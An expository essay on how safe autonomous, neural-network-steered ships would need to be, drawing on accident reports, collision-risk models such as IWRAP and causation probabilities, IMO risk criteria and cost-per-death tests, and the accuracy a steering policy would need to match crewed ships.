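A ship can run aground because of wrong information, even without any interference. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's full investigation report, *MESHKA* (2026), describes the grounding of a 180-metre bulk carrier in the Öresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, on 31 May 2025. The ship's electronic chart system lacked the detailed charts of the strait, and the crew had planned a route straight across a shoal. The ship passed several buoys that were missing from its chart. By the time the master noticed one of them, the ship was already in shallow water, and it ran aground soon afterwards.

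The buoys were the crew's best chance to discover that the chart was incomplete. A policy that took its depths from the same chart would have been equally wrong about the seabed. It would have done better than the crew only if it also had camera images of the buoys and had been trained on charts with buoys missing. Few developers would think to include such charts before reading about an accident like this one.

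GPS interference is common enough that an owner has to plan for it. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Jens Nielsen, the captain of a cargo ship, had no proper GPS signal for a full day between Gdańsk and Gotland. His autopilot stopped working, so the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass. Demokraatti's *Fintraffic* (2026) reports that traffic controllers in Finland prevented eight possible groundings in 2025, though some may not have involved interference.

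Nielsen's crew managed because they had a second way to steer. The Swedish Maritime Administration recommends at least two independent ways of fixing a ship's position, such as radar and visual landmarks. Software can also fix a position without satellites, for example by matching the radar image of a coastline to the chart. With enough simulated interference in training, a policy could learn to rely on these methods when they disagree with the satellite position. On the open sea there is no coastline to match, so more training could make the policy cautious but couldn't enable it to work out where the ship is.

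The second source also has to be independent, which is hard to ensure. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes how one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* began to give wrong positions in 2022. The false position appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS at the same time, so comparing those displays would not have revealed the error. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

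Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* reports that, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation, radar, radios, ship clocks and satellite communications often depend unnecessarily on GNSS signals. Interference with these signals could therefore both falsify an uncrewed ship's position and cut its link to the shore. The network would then become the sole decision maker when its inputs were least reliable, unless the ship had an onboard check that didn't need the satellites.

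### Ships that misread each other

Two ships can each choose a reasonable manoeuvre and still end up in danger, because each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Take A and B on their crossing courses again, 12 minutes before they would collide. A, the give-way vessel, can turn 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind B. If B's software has concluded that A isn't going to give way, it can halve B's speed to let A pass ahead. Ignoring the time the manoeuvres take, the distances are as follows:

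| What happens | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Only A turns | 0.88 nautical miles |
| Only B slows down | 1.07 nautical miles |
| Both act at the same moment | 0.24 nautical miles |

If both systems then detect the problem and reverse their decisions, the ships are on a collision course again, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor.

*COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) studied such interactions for the Swedish Transport Administration. It used two collision-avoidance programs: AIM, which the equipment maker Wärtsilä is developing as an aid for officers, and SHIPMAN, from the company SEAMADE. Both programs follow written rules rather than learned policies. In a simulator, they steered three ships between 144 and 183 metres long through three situations in the waters between Denmark, Sweden and Germany. Human navigators had handled the same situations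 in an earlier project.

One of these situations, near the island of Anholt, shows why three ships are so much harder than two. A container ship is the stand-on vessel towards one tanker and should hold its course, but it should also give way to a second tanker and has little room to starboard. The first tanker should also give way to the second.

Weber and colleagues set AIM to react either 12 or 18 minutes before the closest approach and varied how much space it tried to keep around each ship. In one of the three situations, they also mixed ships that ran AIM with ships that ran SHIPMAN. Some combinations produced orderly tracks similar to those of the human navigators, and others produced erratic ones. The outcome was very sensitive to the settings, nearby shallow water and each ship's planned route. The human tracks were orderly throughout, although navigators differ in experience and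 may interpret the rules differently. Weber and colleagues leave open whether this is because navigators understand the rules in much the same way or because they adapt better to each other.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Weber and colleagues compared the tracks by eye and did not calculate collision rates. Their tests had calm water, no current and almost no sensor error, so the results at sea might be worse. However, AIM was still under development, and it advises officers, who can choose between its suggestions and modify them.

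A learned policy might do better than these programs because it can adjust its timing to the situation, while their settings are fixed. Weber and colleagues think this would take more advanced networks and a massive amount of data, and that different networks might still weigh the same factors differently and get in each other's way. Sharing a policy doesn't guarantee coordination either. In Pham and colleagues' simulator, ships still collided when copies of one imitation policy steered all the large ones. But that policy had only learned to copy recorded ships, so the result is weak evidence about policies that practise against each other from the start.

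People can also misjudge what a machine will do. In a crossing, SHIPMAN begins to give way at a distance of 30 ship lengths. If ship A were 169 metres long, that would be just under ten minutes before the collision with B, whereas AIM at its longer setting would react 18 minutes before. B's officer might wait eight minutes longer to see A give way if A runs SHIPMAN, and may by then have decided that A won't.

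Acting very early can be confusing too. Porathe describes a system that predicts a dangerous encounter several hours before a human navigator would, and manoeuvres in a way that makes no sense to officers nearby. The proposed remedy is for ships in autonomous mode to identify themselves, with a special AIS symbol and perhaps a purple light at night. This works if officers know how such ships behave. But Zhang and colleagues' policy complied with the COLREGs in only about half of its encounters, so an officer who saw the light on a ship it steered still wouldn't know what to expect.

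Clement and colleagues warn that if autonomous ships obey the rules very predictably, malicious actors could exploit this to divert them from their course. For instance, a fast boat that kept approaching from starboard could make ship A turn again and again. An officer would soon become suspicious, but a policy that treats each approach as a new encounter might never detect the pattern.

More data would help with interaction if it showed how people respond to autonomous ships, but little such data exists because there are so few of these ships. The data would also go out of date as officers got used to the ships and changed their behaviour. Data from one developer's ships would not make another developer's policy compatible with those ships. To make policies compatible, Weber and colleagues want universally accepted standards and a common set of algorithms that reflects how professional mariners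 would act.

### One mistake on many ships

If 500 ships run the same learned policy and it responds wrongly to a long tow, all 500 will make that mistake whenever they meet such a tow in similar conditions, whereas an officer who misjudges one endangers a single ship. A faulty update could also introduce a new mistake to the whole fleet within days.

Crewed ships already have some of the same problems because they use the same products. After the *MESHKA* grounding, the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority recommended that the manufacturer of the electronic chart system tell users about one of the system's limitations. It also asked the chart provider to make it clearer when somebody has deselected available charts along a planned route. Other ships may use the same products, so their crews could have been misled in the same way. But those crews had different habits, and some would have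 noticed the missing buoys in time.

Ships that run the same policy also lose a protection that the COLREGs rely on. If ship A fails to give way, ship B can still act, and two human officers are unlikely to make matching mistakes in the same few minutes. But if both ships run the same policy and its training never covered their situation, both may fail. How much this raises the collision rate depends on how many ships share the policy and how often they meet.

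When ships share a policy, one correction can repair all of them, whereas retraining one officer does nothing for other officers. A fleet of 500 ships will also encounter a rare situation far sooner than a single ship would, and if its owners report near misses, the developer may be able to fix the fault before anyone is hurt. But retraining changes weights that affect other situations too, so a policy retrained to handle tows might do worse with fishing boats.

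More data can remove a fault once somebody has found it, but it does not make copies of a network independent, because they all have the same weights. Even different networks from two developers may have the same gaps if both developers use the same AIS records and the same simulator.

Weber and colleagues want a common set of algorithms. If every ship ran the same software, ships could predict each other's movements better, but they would also share every fault in it. One compromise is to standardise behaviour, such as how early a give-way vessel must turn in open water and how much room it must leave. Developers would still build and train their systems separately, with different data where they can get it.

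## How safe are crewed ships, and how much risk is accepted?

Crewed ships rarely collide. Traffic modellers assume that about one in 10,000 pairs of ships on a collision course actually collides, and a rough calculation gives three or four collisions a year for every 1,000 ships operating. IMO risk assessments usually treat a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for crew members and above 1 in 10,000 for passengers and people ashore. Below those limits, the risk still has to be reduced as far as is reasonable. The MASS Code doesn't explain how to apply such limits to a ship with nobody on board, whose collisions can only kill people outside it.

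### Accidents per ship-year

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of ship-years, and both numbers are uncertain. Allianz counted 2,818 shipping incidents worldwide in 2025. The world fleet has about 100,000 ships of at least 100 gross tonnage. If the count covers that fleet, there were about 28 incidents per 1,000 ship-years, or 13 excluding machinery damage and failures.

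Excluding loss of propulsion, collisions make up about a quarter of the ship events in EMSA's casualty data. Applying that share to the 13 accidents per 1,000 ship-years gives three or four collisions. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, because Allianz and EMSA classify accidents differently and a database may count a collision between two ships as one event or two.

Rates for one type of ship depend heavily on which ships the analyst includes. A study of cruise ships for EMSA excluded high-speed craft and counted only ships of at least 1,000 gross tonnage and 80 metres, built after 1981 and inspected by a member of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). These filters suit the writing of rules for modern cruise ships, but the resulting rate would be a poor baseline for an old coaster. The comparison by NorthStandard and ShipIn suggests that safety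 also varies a lot with how well a ship is run.

Crews and owners also don't report every accident. To allow for this, Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a proposal to amend IMO's guidelines on risk assessment, recommends that risk models typically give a higher risk than the historical data do. If crews report only half of their minor collisions, an autonomous ship that logs every one could look twice as dangerous as a crewed ship that has just as many. Comparing only accidents that nobody can hide, such as sinkings and deaths, would be fairer, but these are so rare that the comparison would take much longer.

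### Collisions that would happen if nobody acted

Accident records show how often crews failed, but not how often they had to act. Traffic-risk models fill this gap by calculating the number of collision candidates. Friis-Hansen (2007), in *Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies*, traces the method to two studies from 1974, by Fujii and colleagues in Japan and by MacDuff in the Dover Strait. MacDuff calculated how many ships would collide if they were scattered at random across the strait and sailed blind. The answer was far higher than the number of real collisions, so he multiplied it by a correction factor, the causation probability:

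$$\text{collisions per year} = N_G \times P_C.$$

$N_G$ is the number of candidates per year and $P_C$ is the share that end in a collision. IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, uses the same formula in its waterway risk program, IWRAP. IALA's *Interpretation of causation factors in IWRAP* defines $P_C$ as the probability that two ships on a collision course fail to avoid each other.

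The number of candidates comes from geometry. For two streams of similar ships meeting head-on in a channel of length $L$, Friis-Hansen's formula becomes

$$N_G = L\,\frac{V_1+V_2}{V_1V_2}\,Q_1Q_2\,P_G, \qquad P_G = \Phi\!\left(\frac{B-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{B+\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

$V$ is the speed of each stream and $Q$ is the number of ships that pass per hour, so $N_G$ is also per hour. $P_G$ is the chance that two meeting ships are on overlapping tracks. It depends on their average breadth $B$, the average sideways distance $\mu$ between the two streams and the combined sideways spread $\sigma$. $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

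Suppose 10,000 ships a year sail each way through a channel 20 nautical miles long. Every ship is 20 metres wide and travels at 12 knots. Each ship then passes about four oncoming ships, which makes about 38,000 meetings a year. Each ship's sideways position varies with a standard deviation of 150 metres, so $\sigma$ is 212 metres.

| Layout of the channel | Meetings on overlapping tracks | Candidates per year | Expected collisions, with $P_C$ = 0.5 in 10,000 |
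|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams use the middle | 7.5% | 2,900 | One in 7 years |
| The streams are 500 metres apart | 0.47% | 180 | One in 110 years |

The crews are equally good in both channels, but one channel has 16 times as many collisions as the other. A low collision rate on a route may therefore be due more to its traffic lanes than to its officers, so an autonomous ship's record should be compared with that of crewed ships in the same waters.

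An illustrative ship that passes through the first channel 35 times a year meets about ten collision candidates in that time. With a causation probability of 1 in 10,000, it collides about once in 1,000 ship-years. The world average estimated above would correspond to about 35 candidates a year at the same probability, so the illustrative ship meets fewer than average.

The model is so simple that, as IALA notes, its head-on calculation can make a single ship collide with itself. IALA's *Topical matters* adds that IWRAP estimates only how often accidents happen and leaves their consequences to the analyst, so a bump between two barges and a tanker striking a ferry each count as one collision.

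### Where "one in 10,000" comes from

Friis-Hansen lists the default causation probabilities for GRISK, the program of which IWRAP is a reduced version. The probabilities are based mainly on observations by Fujii and Mizuki, who also gave a range for each value.

| Type of accident | Default, per 10,000 candidates | Fujii and Mizuki's range |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on collision | 0.5 | 0.2–1.1 |
| Overtaking collision | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |
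| Crossing collision | 1.3 | 0.6–2.8 |
| Grounding after a missed turn | 1.6 | 0.9–2.9 |

So the usual figure of 1 in 10,000 is about right for an average encounter. Most published studies use IALA's default values unless they have local data, according to *Theory (what is calculated)*, part of the documentation for the open-source risk program OMRAT.

Local values vary far more than the defaults suggest. For head-on meetings, Friis-Hansen's survey of the literature lists 0.27 per 10,000 in the Øresund and 5.18 in the Dover Strait before ships there had separate traffic lanes, which is 19 times as high. Fog also raises the values. Fujii and Mizuki's values apply where visibility is below one kilometre about 3% of the time, and they suggest doubling them where the figure is 3% to 10% and multiplying them by eight where it is 10% to 30%.

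Researchers obtained most of these figures by dividing recorded collisions by calculated candidates, so the figures don't directly measure how often officers make errors. If a model assumes that ships spread out at random when they keep to lanes, it gets the number of candidates wrong, and the causation probability will be wrong too. Friis-Hansen warns that values fitted to a crude traffic model cannot be used directly in a more detailed one. He also reports that an earlier version of the program agreed well with accident records on three ferry routes. That is somewhat reassuring, but analysts typically adjust the causation probability to match such records, so good agreement is partly to be expected.

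Friis-Hansen also calculated the probability without starting from collision counts. He used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities and not a neural network. It includes the weather, the state of the radar, the officer's training and stress, and how often the officer looks out of the window. For two conventional ships, the result was 0.90 per 10,000 candidates. The weighted average from Fujii and Mizuki's data is 0.84, with head-on meetings given half the weight and the other two types a quarter each. The two figures are close, although Friis-Hansen's depends on probabilities that someone had to choose.

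The same calculation gave 0.3 per 10,000 for two ships whose bridges were equipped for a single officer to keep the lookout. If this is correct, better bridge equipment alone makes collisions a third as likely, and the MASS Code's "conventional ship" could mean either kind of ship. Much of the data also comes from an older generation of ships. No ship had AIS in 1974, and crews with modern equipment may do better than the crews in MacDuff's data.

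A causation probability is the chance that the officers on both ships fail to react in time. If it is 1 in 10,000 and the two officers fail equally often and independently, each fails in 1 of 100 collision candidates, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But both ships are in the same fog and the same crowded strait, so the officers' failures are probably linked, and one officer's failure rate can't be calculated from collision counts alone.

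Groundings work in a similar way. IALA's *Predicting Grounding Frequencies* counts as candidates the ships whose tracks lead to the obstacle, and then takes the share that fail to avoid it. An officer who forgets to turn at a bend may still notice the mistake before the ship reaches the shoal. The default assumption is that the officer checks the position every 180 seconds on average. In the formula OMRAT uses, the chance of still not having noticed after a distance $d$ at speed $V$ is

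$$e^{-d/(aV)},$$

where $a$ is the average time between checks. At 12 knots a ship covers 0.6 miles in 180 seconds, so if the shoal is 1.8 miles beyond the bend, the chance is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Suppose 10,000 ships a year turn at this bend and 30% of them are on tracks that would lead to the shoal. With the default of 1.6 per 10,000, one ship runs aground about every 42 years. If the shoal were only 0.6 miles away, it would be one about every six years.

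### How much risk IMO accepts

IMO weighs the risks of shipping with a method called Formal Safety Assessment (FSA). IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* describes the method as partly a response to the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. According to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), Britain brought the idea to IMO in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002. The latest revision of the guidelines is MSC-MEPC.2/Circ.12/Rev.3.

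In the five steps of a formal safety assessment (FSA), analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, look for ways to reduce them, compare costs with benefits and make recommendations. FSA is meant to help IMO write rules for whole classes of ships. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to state explicitly that FSA is not in itself a technique for assessing risk. A flag state deciding whether to approve a particular autonomous ship can use the risk limits, but they were not designed for that decision.

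The simplest limits concern the risk to one person. These are the customary values, as the chance of dying in a year:

| Person | Intolerable above | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Passenger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public ashore | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The usual reason for giving crew members the looser limit is that they are paid to be on the ship and have some control over what happens there. This limit is so loose that a ship with 20 people on board, each facing the maximum allowed risk, would average one death every 50 years. A fleet of 1,000 such ships would average 20 deaths a year.

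There are two boundaries because risk is continuous, and drawing a single line between acceptable and unacceptable is generally considered impractical (Spouge, 2015). Risks between the boundaries have to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the owner or regulator should keep reducing them until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. According to the guidelines, most shipping risks fall in this region, although nobody has yet verified this for all ship types.

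Limits for individuals don't distinguish between 100 accidents that each kill one person and one accident that kills 100. For this, analysts use an FN curve, which shows for each number $N$ how often accidents kill $N$ or more people. The limit is usually a line of the form

$$F(N) = \frac{F_1}{N},$$

where $F_1$ is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death. If $F_1$ were once in 100 ship-years, accidents that kill 100 or more would have to be rarer than once in 10,000 ship-years.

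Accidents that kill hundreds are so rare that there may be no data on them. Germany and IACS proposed a paragraph warning analysts not to discard such accidents for being rare. But they also proposed that an assessment of only one type of accident, for which a complete FN curve isn't possible, may simply look for cost-efficient safety measures. A study of a collision-avoidance network might well be that kind of assessment, and it could then skip the test that deals with ferries.

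### The price of preventing a death

In the middle region, whether a safety measure is worth having depends on what it costs to prevent one death. There are two versions of the calculation:

$$\text{GCAF} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R}, \qquad \text{NCAF} = \frac{\Delta C - \Delta B}{\Delta R}.$$

$\Delta C$ is the cost of the measure over the ship's life, $\Delta R$ is the number of deaths it prevents and $\Delta B$ is the money it saves, for example on repairs. GCAF is the gross cost of averting a fatality and NCAF is the net cost. Germany and IACS recommend looking at GCAF first, because people who favour a measure can make its NCAF look better by counting more economic benefits.

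For many years, a safety measure met the threshold for cost-effectiveness if it cost less than US$3 million per death prevented. Germany and IACS proposed raising this to US$8.7 million, based on 2019 data, with half that amount for accidents that can kill but not injure. DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)* confirms that the committee agreed on an updated threshold when it revised the guidelines.

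Suppose a better radar costs $50,000 over 25 years and halves the illustrative ship's collision rate, from one per 1,000 ship-years to one per 2,000. Over those 25 years it prevents an average of 0.0125 collisions. If a collision causes an average of 0.5 deaths, the radar prevents 0.00625 deaths, at a gross cost of $8 million per death prevented. It would fail the old test and narrowly pass the proposed one. If a collision also costs $3 million in repairs, the radar saves $37,500 and the net cost falls to $2 million per death prevented, which passes both tests.

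### When nobody is on board

If the same ship had no crew, and four-fifths of the people who died in its collisions had been crew, the radar would prevent only a fifth as many deaths. Its gross cost would rise to $40 million per death prevented and its net cost to $10 million, so it would fail even the proposed test. People on nearby fishing boats would face the same danger as before, but the test would no longer justify the better radar. Applied mechanically, the cost-per-life test would therefore allow uncrewed ships to take less care to protect other people.

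The limits for individuals don't prevent this. It is unclear which limit covers a fisher whose boat an autonomous freighter might run down. She is crew on her own boat but a member of the public with respect to the freighter, and the two limits differ by a factor of ten. The stricter limit, for the public, seems right because she gains nothing from the freighter's voyage.

Even the stricter limit barely constrains a single ship. With the numbers above, a collision kills 0.1 people outside the ship on average, so the illustrative ship would kill one outsider every 10,000 years on average. If 1,000 people regularly use the same waters, each of them has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of being killed by this ship. The ship could collide ten times as often before that chance reached the negligible level. The limits apply to a person's total risk, and each of the hundreds of ships she meets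 adds only a little to it.

The FN curve is a better safeguard because removing the freighter's crew hardly changes the death toll in the worst accidents, which are collisions with ferries and cruise ships where nearly all the victims would be on the other ship. The line above limits accidents that kill at least 100 people to one in 10,000 ship-years. If 1% of the illustrative ship's collisions were that deadly, they would happen once in 100,000 ship-years, which is within the limit. On a route full of ferries, the share might be 20%, and they would happen once in 5,000 ship-years, which is over the limit. Estimating the share requires a model of what happens to the ferry. The collision risk model for passenger ships that Konovessis, Hamann and colleagues updated for EMSA could help with this.

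The sea and the coast remain at risk too. An uncrewed tanker carries as much oil as a crewed one, and nobody is on board to close a valve or put out a fire. The FSA guidelines cover spills separately by converting the tonnes spilled into a monetary cost, and Germany and IACS suggest several sources of spill data for this. That part of the assessment is the same whether or not anybody is on board.

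### Criteria for autonomous ships

A 2015 study by DNV GL, commissioned by EMSA, reviewed the risk criteria of different industries and updated the FN criteria, but it was about how well passenger ships survive flooding. For autonomous ships, the common starting point is that they should be as safe as a conventional ship, as in the MASS Code. De Vos and Hekkenberg, for example, apply this to total risk.

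It matters a great deal what exactly has to be equivalent. Suppose that the illustrative ship had 20 crew members, and that each of them also had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying at work in some other way, such as a fall. These are the collision rates that three versions of equivalence would allow once the crew had left:

| What must not increase | Collisions per 1,000 ship-years | Deaths outside the ship per 1,000 ship-years |
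|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside the ship | 1 | 0.1 |
| All deaths in its collisions | 5 | 0.5 |
| All deaths connected with the ship | 25 | 2.5 |

The last version would let the ship collide once every 40 years because it has no crew aboard to die in accidents such as falls. The argument for it is that fewer people die in total at any rate below 25, and a regulator who insists on 1 may keep crews at sea who could have been safe ashore. But the extra deaths would be on other vessels, among people who gain nothing from the change. The first version therefore looks like the right minimum, at least as long as a safer way to steer an uncrewed ship is available at a tolerable price.

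Even the first version may require fewer collisions than a crewed ship has. After a collision, the crew of the larger ship can often pull survivors out of the water, but an uncrewed ship has no one to do this. If that made its collisions 25% more deadly for the people on the other vessel, its collision rate would have to fall from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000 ship-years to keep their risk the same.

*The Effects of Causation Probability on the Ship* cites a finding that technical failure was the primary cause of 9.4% of collisions and groundings in the Gulf of Finland, and conditions outside the vessel were the primary cause of 25%. A network that steered perfectly could therefore have prevented at most about two-thirds of these accidents if nothing else had changed. Some of the technical failures might also have ended worse with nobody on board to restart the engine.

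Counts of this kind, including de Vos and colleagues' estimates of the lives autonomy might save, are based on accidents involving crewed ships. They leave out the encounters in which crews prevented a collision, about 10,000 for every one that ended in a collision.

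## What accuracy would a network need?

A ship run by a neural network would have to get safely through about 99.99% of collision candidates (encounters that would end in a collision if neither ship acted) to collide no more often than the average crewed ship. This figure includes encounters in which the other ship's actions prevent the collision. The network's own decisions would probably have to be good enough in about 99.98% of candidates, because accident data suggest that the other ship prevents a collision in only some of the encounters that one crew gets wrong. A standard based on good crews would be stricter, and so would one for ferries or tankers.

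### What "accuracy" can measure

Developers use "accuracy" for at least four different measurements. Of these, only the share of collision candidates that end safely converts directly into a collision rate.

For a network that interprets camera images, accuracy is usually the share of objects it labels correctly. Suppose the images show 990 ships and ten kayaks. A network that labels every ship correctly but misses every kayak scores 99%, although it is useless for avoiding kayaks. A network that mistakes 100 tankers for bulk carriers and labels everything else correctly scores only 90%, but those errors may never cause a collision.

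Step accuracy is the share of a network's individual steering decisions that match what an expert would have chosen or what a recorded ship did. If a ship's officer turned 30 degrees and the network turns 25, that counts as an error, though both turns may be safe.

Rule compliance is the share of encounters in which the ship follows the COLREGs. It matters for safety because breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor in an analysis of 513 reported collisions, cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. But the same review notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, so the score depends on the definitions the tester chooses. If ship A waits ten minutes before its 30-degree turn, it passes ship B at 0.73 nautical miles, which meets a half-mile minimum but not a one-mile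 minimum.

Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues point out that compliance also affects risk only indirectly, by influencing what the other ship is likely to do. A ship can obey the rules and still collide with one that doesn't, or break them without colliding. Zhang and colleagues' policy complied in about half of its encounters but collided in only 8.5% of its runs.

Even a count of collisions can mislead if it includes encounters that were never dangerous. The illustrative ship in the 20-mile channel where both streams of traffic use the middle meets about 133 oncoming ships a year, and about ten of these meetings are collision candidates. With its rudder locked, it would still pass the other 123 ships safely, a success rate of 92.5%. A network that got through 99.99% of all 133 meetings might seem as good as an average crew, but it would collide 13 times as often.

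### From failures to collisions per year

If a ship meets $N$ collision candidates a year and a share $a$ of them ends safely, the expected number of collisions per year is

$$C = N(1-a).$$

These are the results for the illustrative ship, with its ten candidates a year. The row for 99.99% matches the average crew.

| Candidates that end safely | Collisions per year | Chance of a collision in 25 years | Collisions per year in a fleet of 500 |
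|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 92% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 22% | 5 |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 99.999% | 0.0001 | 0.25% | 0.05 |

A network with a 99% success rate would therefore have a hundred times as many collisions as an average crew. A single ship using it would still have a 90% chance of avoiding a collision in its first year, so its owner might be satisfied with the network for quite a while.

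The 99.99% needed for parity doesn't depend on how many candidates the ship meets, because a crew on the same route would meet just as many. If the standard is instead a fixed limit on collisions per year, the required accuracy rises with the number of candidates. With a limit of 0.001 collisions a year, if the ship meets 35 candidates a year instead of ten, the network has to resolve 99.997% of them.

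### Many small decisions

A policy that decides every ten seconds makes 120 decisions in the 20 minutes during which A and B approach each other. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 120 are right is

$$0.999^{120} \approx 0.89.$$

So 11% of encounters would contain at least one error. For 99.99% of encounters to be free of errors, the policy could make only about one wrong decision in 1.2 million.

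An encounter can end safely even if the policy makes errors. If the policy holds its course for one step too long before the 30-degree turn, A turns ten seconds late and passes B at a distance of two kilometres, about 23 metres closer than it otherwise would. The policy can correct the error at its next step, ten seconds later. The COLREGs also provide for this kind of correction. Rule 8, which *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) reproduces, requires ships to check the effect of their action until the other ship is past and clear.

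Risk models treat crews the same way. For collisions at bends, IALA assumes that 1 in 100 ships fails to turn where it should. Of the ships this puts on a collision course, it assumes that only 1.3 in 10,000 collide, because somebody on one of the ships usually notices in time.

A policy can also have a high step accuracy and still be dangerous. Suppose two policies each make 120,000 decisions across 1,000 collision candidates and get 120 wrong, which is a step accuracy of 99.9%. The first spreads its errors over more than 100 encounters, corrects each one ten seconds later and never collides. The second makes all its errors in a single encounter, perhaps with a long tow that it doesn't recognise, and collides. Its failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times that of an average crew. Real networks are likely to repeat some errors within an encounter, because the inputs barely change in ten seconds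 and a network that misreads a situation once will often misread it again.

A single early error can also be enough to ground a ship. IALA's *IWRAP Theory* (2008) cites a study of simulated voyages that ended in grounding, in which the main human error often came more than ten minutes earlier. If a policy makes one such error and then chooses the best remaining option every time, it gets 119 of 120 decisions right, but the ship still runs aground.

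### When the other ship can help

The 99.99% describes what two ships achieve together, and a network controls only one of them. We can split the causation probability into the two ships' contributions:

$$P_C = f \times g,$$

where $f$ is the share of candidates in which the network fails and $g$ is the share of those failures in which the other ship fails as well.

If the other ship's officer fails in 1 of 100 candidates, whatever the network does, then $g$ is 0.01. A network that also fails in 1 of 100 would then have one collision in 10,000 candidates, so being right 99% of the time would be enough to match the average crew. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two failures are independent, as the table shows for a network that fails in 1 of 100 candidates.

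| When the network fails, the other ship also fails | Collisions per candidate | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 (independent failures) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 time in 10 (for example, because both are in fog) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Every time (same network, same fault) | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Collisions become much more frequent even if only a modest number of other ships run the same network. Suppose one in ten of the ships that an autonomous ship meets runs the same network and always fails when it does, while the crews on the other nine fail independently in 1 of 100 candidates. Collisions would then be about 11 times as frequent as if all ten failed independently at that rate.

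Groundings offer a rough check on whether crews fail independently, because only one crew can prevent a grounding. If a lone crew failed in 1 of 100 cases, about 1 in 100 ships heading for a shoal would hit it. IALA's default rate for groundings is 1.6 in 10,000, about 60 times lower. Fujii and Mizuki derived a rate of 1.86 in 10,000 for fixed objects such as bridges, using data from Japanese straits.

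If a lone crew fails to avoid another ship about as rarely as it fails to avoid a rock, it fails in roughly 1.7 of 10,000 cases. If two crews failed independently at that rate, only about one candidate in 35 million would end in a collision. The usual estimate of 1 in 10,000 is more than 3,000 times higher. Compared with the figure for fixed objects, the second ship seems to prevent about 30% of collisions in crossings and 73% in head-on meetings, rather than the 99% expected if the crews failed independently.

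The second ship may help so little because both crews have to detect each other in the same weather and visibility. IALA's *Causation Probability Modelling* describes a two-ship model that takes this into account. The ships can also make things worse by both manoeuvring at once. Or the comparison may be unfair, because a rock stays where the chart shows it and may be easier to avoid than a ship. All these figures depend on calculated numbers of candidates, and Fujii and Mizuki's ranges for ships and fixed objects overlap. The exact percentages therefore don't mean much, but they make it look implausible that the second ship would prevent a collision in 99 of 100 cases where the first ship fails.

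If a crew with no help from other ships fails in about 1.9 of 10,000 candidates, a network that also gets no help has to succeed in about 99.98% of them to match it. This figure applies to tests in which the other ships never react, as in most published experiments. If Zhang and colleagues' collision rate is about 2% per dangerous encounter, which is only a guess, it is about 100 times too high. Their test traffic was much denser than most real traffic, so this comparison is only rough.

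### Which crew should the network match?

The MASS Code's conventional-ship standard could refer to an average crew or a good one, and a regulator could ask for more than either. *Investigation into safety acceptance principles for autonomous ships* (Bolbot, Bergström and colleagues, 2025) compares three principles that international rules use, and recommends a mixture of them. The three are equivalent safety, risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and equivalence to well-proven rules and practice. The third principle is hard to apply to a learned policy, because no such policy has a long record of deciding alone.

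These are the main options for the illustrative ship, counting the other ship's help:

| Standard | Failures allowed per 10,000 candidates | Candidates that end safely | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crew | 1 | 99.99% | 0.001 |
| Competent crew | About 0.3 | 99.997% | 0.0003 |
| Ten times better than average | 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.0001 |
| ALARP | No fixed number | Depends on cost | Depends on cost |

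Matching the average crew is the easiest standard to justify. The sea would stay about as safe as it is now, and the figures for the comparison already exist. But the average includes badly run ships, and it varies with local conditions, so the standard is lowest where collisions are most likely. In very foggy waters, where Fujii and Mizuki's causation probability is eight times as high, a network could match the average crew by resolving 99.92% of candidates, and the illustrative ship would collide once every 125 years.

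A competent crew seems to be about three times as safe as an average one. The Bayesian network described earlier gives 0.3 collisions per 10,000 candidates for ships with better-equipped bridges, compared with 0.9 for other ships. For ships that might hit the Great Belt bridges in Denmark, IALA lists a causation probability of 1.1 in 10,000 with a pilot on board and 3.2 in 10,000 without one. Passenger ferries also collide less often than ordinary merchant ships, which IALA attributes to their having two navigators who know the area. The argument for requiring a network to match a competent crew is that it can replace good crews as well as bad ones. If an owner replaced a competent crew with a network only as safe as an average crew, the ship's collision rate would roughly triple.

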